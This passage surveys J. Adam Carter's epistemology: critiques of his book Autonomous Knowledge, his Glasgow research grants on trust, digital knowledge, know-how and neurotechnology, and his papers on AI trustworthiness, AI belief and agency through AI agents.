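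Pritchard has another objection, which doesn't depend on virtue epistemology. In everyday speech we call many things beliefs, including delusions, but theories of knowledge deal with a narrower kind of belief. Pritchard thinks Truetemp's implant produces beliefs only in the everyday sense. If he is right, the ordinary requirement that knowledge involve belief already rules Truetemp out. But if implanted states aren't beliefs in the narrower sense because they don't belong to the person in the right way, then knowledge does require autonomy, as a part of belief. Tweedt raises the same possibility and says that Carter gives no argument against it.

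Sylvan also asks whether all knowledge requires autonomy. Sosa's animal knowledge, the basic kind that needs no reflection, seems not to. Cats have competences too, and can fail to use them properly after too much catnip, but it is hard to believe that they need autonomy to know things. Sylvan thinks the book does show that reflective knowledge requires autonomy, because reflective knowledge involves justified judgement, which has to be autonomous. Carter cannot use this explanation if he treats autonomy and justification as separate.

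### A new kind of defeater

In the book's third chapter, Carter argues that people can also lose knowledge when they get evidence that a belief isn't autonomous. In epistemology, a "defeater" is something that takes away a person's knowledge or justification. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the belief is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to distrust the grounds for it, such as learning that a red light is shining on a wall that looks red. Carter adds heteronomous defeaters, which are new beliefs that indicate that an existing belief isn't autonomous. In his example, the FBI's Director of Behavioral Sciences tells a man that one of his beliefs comes from a memory implanted during an experiment lasting several years.

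This example doesn't clearly require a new category. Most people who learned that someone had implanted a memory in them would also doubt its accuracy, which makes the discovery an ordinary undercutting defeater. A better test would be a man who learns that his implant is highly reliable but that he could never give up the beliefs it produces. It is less obvious whether he would lose his knowledge on learning this. If the implant was already stopping his belief from being knowledge, the discovery didn't defeat any knowledge.

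### Know-how

Carter extends the argument to know-how using the example of a chip that makes its owner play a particular chess move without understanding why. He denies that the owner knows how to make the move, because he thinks know-how requires a skill that the person exercises autonomously. Tweedt replies that the owner may know how if the skill is well integrated with his other abilities, and may not have the skill at all if it isn't.

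Here Carter borrows from theories of moral responsibility, although he had said that knowing facts requires a different kind of autonomy. The person must have guidance control over the action, which means that the action comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and belongs to the person. A mechanism belongs to people if they reasonably see themselves as the source of what it produces and as fair targets for reactions such as praise and blame.

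Tweedt objects that an implant could produce this attitude too, along with reasons for holding it. Carter himself finds this kind of problem in accounts of autonomy based on a person's present state of mind. Tweedt recommends that Carter require people to actually be both the source of what the mechanism produces and fair targets for praise and blame. That would fit better with the rest of the book, though Carter would still have to explain what makes someone the source of an action when a chip is involved.

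Carter allows that someone who has had an implant from birth can have know-how that depends on it, because they have had time to learn when it goes wrong and to adjust. Someone with a new implant can gain such know-how with enough practice. This is a sensible view of how people master a device, but Tweedt points out that learning to correct a mechanism's errors sounds like improving a skill. If that is also how the mechanism comes to belong to the person, then autonomy is not independent of skill. He adds that if practice can produce know-how, a Truetemp who has learned to rely on his implant should be able to know the temperature.

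The requirement that people take a certain view of their own actions may also exclude young children and animals from having know-how. Carter appeals to work by Pritchard to solve this problem. In *A Problem for Autonomous Know-How*, Ian Robertson (2024) argues that the appeal fails and that Carter hasn't shown how agents without a sophisticated grasp of how they act can have know-how.

Gloria Andrada, who has since written with Carter on know-how and technology, points out that he requires autonomy for enhanced know-how but not for all ordinary know-how. This lets him say that young children know how to do things, but Andrada thinks that he should require autonomy for both kinds and that young children can meet the requirement. That would be more consistent, if the requirement is modest enough for a child to meet. Robertson's objection suggests that Carter's current version is too demanding.

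### Why autonomy is worth having

In the last chapter Carter returns to the subject of his thesis, the value of knowledge. He argues that autonomous beliefs are good because they are our own and help to make us epistemic agents, an idea he takes from Christine Korsgaard's Kantian account of how people constitute themselves as agents. Carter says this value is extrinsic but not instrumental, like the value a grandmother's ring can have because of its connection to her, even if it isn't useful for anything.

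Carter contrasts his account with an earlier one by Sylvan, on which truth is the basic epistemic value and rational beliefs are good because they show respect for it. Carter objects that an autonomous belief could show respect for truth in a way that isn't itself autonomous. Sylvan replies that respect someone else has forced on a person isn't genuine respect. He thinks the two accounts are compatible, and that his can explain why the value is specifically epistemic. This is an advantage because a person's autonomous mistakes also help make them who they are, and Carter needs to explain why getting things right is better as far as knowledge is concerned.

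Nikolaj Jang Lee Linding Pedersen and Peter J. Graham also criticise this part of the book. They are not convinced that knowledge requires autonomy, but they assume it does in order to discuss Carter's claims about value, including his explanation of why knowledge is worth more than any of its parts. Tweedt adds that even if autonomy is valuable, this doesn't show that it is a separate part of knowledge, since it could be part of what makes a justified belief valuable.

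### The 2026 replies

In "Autonomous knowledge: responses to my critics", which *Inquiry* published online in 2026, Carter answered five commentaries, by Andrada, Kevin McCain, Jesús Vega-Encabo, Pritchard, and Pedersen and Graham, on the book. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, he discusses how autonomy applies to know-how and cognitive development, as well as the resilience of virtue epistemology and of evidentialism, the view that justification depends on a person's evidence. These topics overlap with Sylvan's main objection and the worry about simple agents.

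Tweedt, Sylvan, Robertson and Schwengerer are not among the five, and the publication list on Carter's University of Glasgow page shows no separate reply to any of them. Carter could probably meet Tweedt's point about the shedding clause and Schwengerer's about partial bypassing by amending the definition. Tweedt's point about what makes a mechanism someone's own would be harder to answer, because the most obvious answer, that the person has learned to use it well, makes autonomy part of skill. To answer Sylvan, Carter would also need a case of apt belief without autonomy. He has continued to work on the subject, including in "Ignorance and autonomous belief", a paper with Oscar Piedrahita that the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* accepted in 2025.

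## The Glasgow projects on trust, digital knowledge, know-how and AI

Piedrahita was also on the team for one of the five large research grants that Carter has led or helped to lead at Glasgow. The figures below come from Carter's University of Glasgow page, except those for the neurotechnology project, which come from Academia Europaea.

| Project | Funder | Sum | Dates | Leader and main partners |
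|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Virtue Epistemology of Trust | Leverhulme Trust | £254,871 | 2020–23 | Carter, with Kelp and Simion |
| Digital Knowledge | Arts and Humanities Research Council | £980,602 | September 2022 – May 2026 | Carter, with Kallestrup (Aberdeen) |
| Expanding Autonomy | Arts and Humanities Research Council | £974,052 | September 2022 – September 2026 | Neil Levy (Oxford), with Carter |
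| KNOW-HOW | European Research Council | €2,480,625 | 2025–30 | Carter |
| Navigating the Neural Frontier | UK Research and Innovation | about £994,598 | 2026–28 | Carter, with philosophers and scientists at Glasgow and Oxford |

### Trust as an attempt

The main result of the trust project is Carter's book *A Telic Theory of Trust* (2024). A telic theory assesses something as an attempt with an aim. In the book's abstract on PhilPeople, Carter describes trust as a kind of "aimed performance" that can be successful, competent and apt, the standards Sosa applied to the archer's shot.

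Suppose the owner of a café asks an employee, Dana, to take the day's money to the bank. His trust is successful if she does so, competent if he is good at judging whom to trust with money, and apt if it succeeds because he is good at this. If he hands the cash to a passing stranger who happens to be honest, his trust succeeds without being competent. Now suppose he chose Dana after years of seeing her behave honestly, but she has secretly run into debt and sets out to steal the money. Outside the bank she sees the owner's brother, loses her nerve and deposits it. The owner judged well, but his trust succeeded by luck, so it is successful and competent without being apt.

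The comparison with archery is weaker on the question of credit. Unlike an arrow, Dana decides whether to bank the money, and if she does, most of the credit is hers. If apt trust requires the success to be due mainly to the truster's competence, hardly anyone trusts aptly. If a smaller share is enough, Carter has to say how much, which is the same problem that Jenny and her directions posed for knowledge. He could say that the owner succeeds by giving the money to an honest person, but then the owner's trust would succeed even if Dana left the bag on a bus. A better reply would be that trust and trustworthiness are two parts of a joint success, and that each person deserves credit for one part. This would fit Carter's view that trustworthiness is also a kind of performance.

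People also sometimes trust others in order to make them more trustworthy, as when parents leave a teenager who has let them down before in charge of the house. Carter discusses such cases in "Therapeutic Trust" (2024). This may be a poor way to get the house looked after but very good parenting. If trust has only one aim, the theory has to count the benefit to the teenager as separate from trusting well.

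### Digital knowledge and deferral

Carter and Kallestrup's project on digital knowledge set out to describe the intellectual virtues that people need when they rely on digital technology. It employed two postdocs and a doctoral student. In *Digital Knowledge* (2024), Carter starts from two changes in how people get information. People now store much of the information they need on computers, so someone whose online calendar went down might not know where to be next week. Machine learning, often applied to huge datasets, increasingly produces discoveries that human thinking used to produce.

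The calendar resembles Otto's notebook, except that Otto wrote his own entries, while colleagues can add meetings to someone's calendar before that person has seen them. If someone can believe an entry without ever having endorsed it, people could acquire beliefs about next week's meetings while asleep. Discoveries by machines raise a different problem, because there may be no one who has worked through the evidence and can vouch for the result. Someone who accepts such a discovery is more like Jenny asking for directions than like Otto consulting his notes.

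Philosophers use "deferral" to mean adopting a view because an authority holds it. Carter and Kallestrup's "Virtuous Deferral" appeared online in the journal *Noûs* in 2026. The European Commission's CORDIS record for Carter's later project, KNOW-HOW, lists the paper as one of the project's publications.

Sosa contrasts a practical domain, where we defer to experts for useful information, with a humanistic one, where we want to understand the answers to questions of value for ourselves. In *Epistemic Deferral, Gnoseology and Intellectual Ethics*, Kallestrup and Cavasin argue that this picture is too simple, because intellectual ethics, which concerns how we ought to conduct our inquiries, matters just as much in the practical domain. This seems right, since a patient who takes a doctor's word about a dose can still choose the doctor carelessly or fail to ask a question that any sensible patient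 would ask.

### Autonomy that depends on others

Levy and Carter's project began from a similar difficulty. People want to make up their own minds, but they depend on doctors, mechanics and other experts who know more than they do. The project's University of Oxford web page, *Epistemic Autonomy*, illustrates the problem with the arguments over Covid lockdowns, in which health authorities and their opponents both cited experts. Telling the public to do their own research doesn't help much if they are unlikely to do better than the experts.

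In *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, Levy (2023) argued that "intellectual autonomy" is at best a misleading name for the virtue people need when judging what others tell them, because judging it well means thinking with others. In *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others*, which MIT Press published on 13 October 2026 and made free to read, Carter and Levy keep the term but argue that the autonomy worth having requires dependence on other people, as well as on tools and technology. They reject the ideal, associated with Descartes, of a thinker who acquires knowledge alone. On their view, people govern their own beliefs and attention partly by working with others and trusting them.

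The project team calls these outside supports "scaffolding" and asks when they stop helping people think and become paternalistic. The question matters for nudges, which steer people by changing how they encounter information or options. Carter's definition in *Autonomous Knowledge* gives little guidance because nearly any nudge would pass its test, as Schwengerer's coloured statements may, since people can easily revise the resulting beliefs. To separate helpful scaffolding from manipulation, Carter and Levy need an account of how people govern their thinking over time, which a test for single beliefs cannot provide.

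The team also considers it less problematic to defer to experts about facts, such as whether a vaccine is safe, than about values, such as whether the community's welfare should come before the individual's. The distinction is sound, but expert advice often combines the two. A recommendation to close schools, for example, depends on how a disease spreads and how much weight to give children's education. To defer only about the facts, people first have to work out which parts of the advice are factual.

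Besides the book, the team produced a free online course on intellectual autonomy, which opened in March 2025 and covers the use of tools like ChatGPT to do some of our thinking. Carter also wrote a short article, "Brainpower: Use it or Lose it?", for the project's website.

### Know-how as control

Carter's largest grant funds a five-year study of know-how that began in October 2025. He says in the project summary that epistemologists, philosophers of action and language, and cognitive scientists study the subject separately and disagree about whether it mainly concerns thought processes or behaviour. He hypothesises that know-how disposes a person "not just to success but to creditworthy control".

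A sailing example shows the difference. In a steady breeze, a beginner might cross a harbour by pointing the boat at the far side and tying down the tiller. An experienced sailor crosses by correcting for each gust. Both arrive, but only the experienced sailor would have arrived if the wind had changed. If an autopilot had made the corrections, the boat would have been under control, but the sailor would not have deserved the credit. Carter proposes that control takes the same form in judgement as in action. A doctor who revises a diagnosis as test results come in would exercise the same kind of control as the experienced sailor.

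The project is at an early stage. Besides "Virtuous Deferral", CORDIS lists "Virtue Epistemology for the Zetetic Turn", a paper on inquiry that Carter wrote with Willard-Kyle for *Mind*. Cambridge University Press has also accepted a book by Carter and Kearl, *Knowing How and Learning How*, whose subtitle includes the phrase "an epistemic theory of control".

According to its CORDIS description, the framework has "minimal metaphysical commitments" and applies to both biological and artificial intelligence. Control is the easier half of the hypothesis to apply to a machine, since a chess program plainly adjusts its play to its opponent's moves. Credit is harder because the program presumably doesn't take the view of its own actions that *Autonomous Knowledge* requires for know-how. Carter must either weaken this requirement or deny that the program has know-how. Weakening it would be the better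 choice, since that would also make it easier to attribute know-how to young children and animals.

Devices also complicate human know-how. Anti-intellectualists such as Carter explain know-how through ability. *Smart Moral Technologies and Anti-Intellectualism about Abilities* defines the view as the claim that someone knows how to do a thing because they can do it intentionally. Andrada and Carter examined the problems technology creates for this view in a 2025 paper. A driver who can cross an unfamiliar city only with satellite navigation can still do it intentionally, so she seems to know how. But then she loses the know-how when her phone battery runs out, although nothing about her has changed. An anti-intellectualist can accept this result by treating the phone as part of her ability, or can say that she knows only how to follow directions. The second answer is closer to what most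 people would say, but it means that being able to do something intentionally isn't always enough for know-how.

### Neurotechnology

Carter's newest grant concerns real devices, unlike the imaginary brain implants in his book. University of Glasgow's *UofG researchers awarded £1m UKRI grant bringing together philosophy and neurotechnology* (2026) lists the project's philosophers as Carter, Gordon and Kelp at Glasgow and Simion, who is now at Oxford. They are working with Daniele Faccio, Simon Hanslmayr, Monika Harvey and Lars Muckli, neuroscientists and quantum physicists from the Glasgow Centre for Neurotechnology. The team is setting up the MindTech Research Lab to study technologies that repair or enhance brain functions, and to develop new ones with the help of philosophy. Carter said he wanted to understand how such technologies "can help improve cognition in a responsible way".

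According to Daily Nous' *Major Grant Awarded for Work on the Philosophy of Neurotechnology* (2026), the team asks which techniques for reading from and writing to the brain will be feasible in the next five to ten years, and which of these deserve priority for their benefits to thinking. They also ask whether neurotechnology will make people easier to manipulate or misinform, and how enhancement might affect autonomy, authenticity and responsibility. The team expects wireless communication by thought to be widely available soon. This is a bold forecast, and the project's own question about feasibility is a reason for caution. The questions about manipulation are worth asking even if the forecast is wrong, since a device meant only to restore lost memories could also implant false ones.

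### Trustworthy AI

Carter's first paper about the trustworthiness of AI was a comment on work by his colleagues Simion and Kelp. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) argue that an AI is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to meet the obligations that come from its functions. A heart ought to pump blood because that is its function, and in the same sense a system for diagnosing cancer ought to recognise tumours. Many philosophers think instead that being trustworthy requires good will or virtue, which would exclude today's AI.

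Carter accepts that a machine can have obligations of this kind without having a human-like mind, but in work published later in 2023 he questions which functions count. A diagnostic system's function is to represent something accurately, but he points out that most AI systems have other functions. DeepMind's AlphaCode is meant to write useful code, and YouTube's recommender system is meant to keep people watching. Carter, who had studied the recommender with Mark Alfano and others, regards it as a known source of conspiracy theories. If every function counts, the recommender is perfectly trustworthy as long as it keeps people watching. If only accuracy counts, neither system is trustworthy, even though AlphaCode has no comparable fault. Carter calls these objections "quibbles" with a promising account.

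Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, agree that excluding AlphaCode would be a mistake, so they let every function count. They say the recommender is trustworthy for keeping people watching but not for preventing conspiracy theories, because it has no such function. They compare it to a gang member who promptly carries out a killing for his boss. His act is abhorrent, but he is a trustworthy gang member. In their view, moral norms may give us reason to change the recommender or stop using it, but they don't affect how trustworthy it is.

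The comparison shows that something can be trustworthy in a bad role, but the gang member is trustworthy from his boss's point of view, and viewers are not in the boss's position. They rely on YouTube to find something worth watching, while the system serves the company's interest in advertising. Carter's own theory describes the problem better, since a viewer's trust fails when the system doesn't do what the viewer entrusted to it. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the original paper, in which Simion and Kelp promised to explain why scientists and policymakers expect trustworthy AI to be just. If moral norms have no bearing on trustworthiness, it is unclear where that expectation comes from.

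### Whether AI can believe

Most epistemologists hold that knowing something involves believing it. In *Can AI Believe?* (2024), a short commentary on the paper "Can AI Know?", Piedrahita and Carter question whether AI systems meet this condition. The dispute concerns the difference between a dispositional belief and a disposition to believe. People who are asleep still have the dispositional belief that Paris is in France, because the information is stored in memory. Most people have never considered whether an elephant has cycled across the Alps. They are disposed to believe that none has as soon as the question comes up, but it is doubtful that they believed it already.

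The reply, *Believing Bots* (2024), argues that AI systems can have dispositional beliefs of a kind suited to knowledge, and not just dispositions to believe. It compares these beliefs to certain perceptual and manipulated beliefs in humans. If a language model gives the same answer however someone words the question, and uses that answer to work out other things, it has something like a stored belief. If the answer changes with the wording, the model seems better described as having a disposition to produce sentences.

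Carter has another reason to resist the comparison with manipulated beliefs. He grants that Truetemp has beliefs about the temperature, but not that he knows it, so he could accept that AI systems have similar beliefs and still deny that they know anything.

### Acting through an AI agent

Carter's 2026 paper "Who Acts When the Machine Decides?" concerns agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In the abstract on PhilPeople, he argues that such systems fit neither philosophers' theories of tool use nor their theories of delegation. The user sets a goal and the system chooses how to reach it. Suppose Ruth tells a system to get her to Lisbon by Friday for under £200, and it buys a suitable ticket. Carter asks what connects her intention to the result, so that she has done something intentionally and not just been lucky.

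One of the five approaches he tests is a minimal view inspired by Donald Davidson, who held that people act intentionally when their reasons cause their actions in the right way. Ruth's request certainly caused the purchase. But Davidson also described a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope. The thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip. His wish causes the fall, yet he doesn't drop the man intentionally. Similarly, if the system misread Ruth's request and found the right ticket by mistake, her request would have caused the purchase only by accident.

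Another approach separates the principal, who gives the instruction, from the agent, who carries it out. On this view, Ruth intentionally makes the request and the system intentionally buys the ticket. This is a natural way to describe hiring a travel agent, but applied to AI it seems to require that the system have intentions. Anyone who doubts that AI can have beliefs will also doubt that it can have intentions.

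Carter also considers strong views about practical knowledge, in a tradition that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe, on which people do something intentionally only if they know they are doing it. Ruth may not know which website the system is using, or whether it has started. Carter already doubted this requirement in ordinary cases. In "A virtue theoretic approach to practical knowledge" (2025), he grants that it excludes luck well, but objects that it makes intentional action "luminous", so that people could never act intentionally without knowing it.

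In the spirit of the KNOW-HOW project, one could answer by appealing to Ruth's skill in using the system. She might know which tasks it handles well, how to word a request and when to check the result. She would then have some control over the outcome without choosing the means, and could deserve credit for it, unlike someone who types a vague request and gets lucky. How much of the credit is hers would still be unsettled, and her share would presumably shrink as systems come to require less skill to instruct.

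### Public statements on AI policy

Carter's papers on AI deal with trust, belief and action. Judging by their titles, none of the publications since 2021 on his University of Glasgow page is mainly about regulating AI or catastrophic risks from it. The closest to a policy statement on that page is written evidence on disinformation, which J. Adekola and colleagues submitted to the UK Parliament in 2025 in response to a call for evidence on efforts to undermine democracy. It concerns how people spread disinformation and distrust of experts and institutions.
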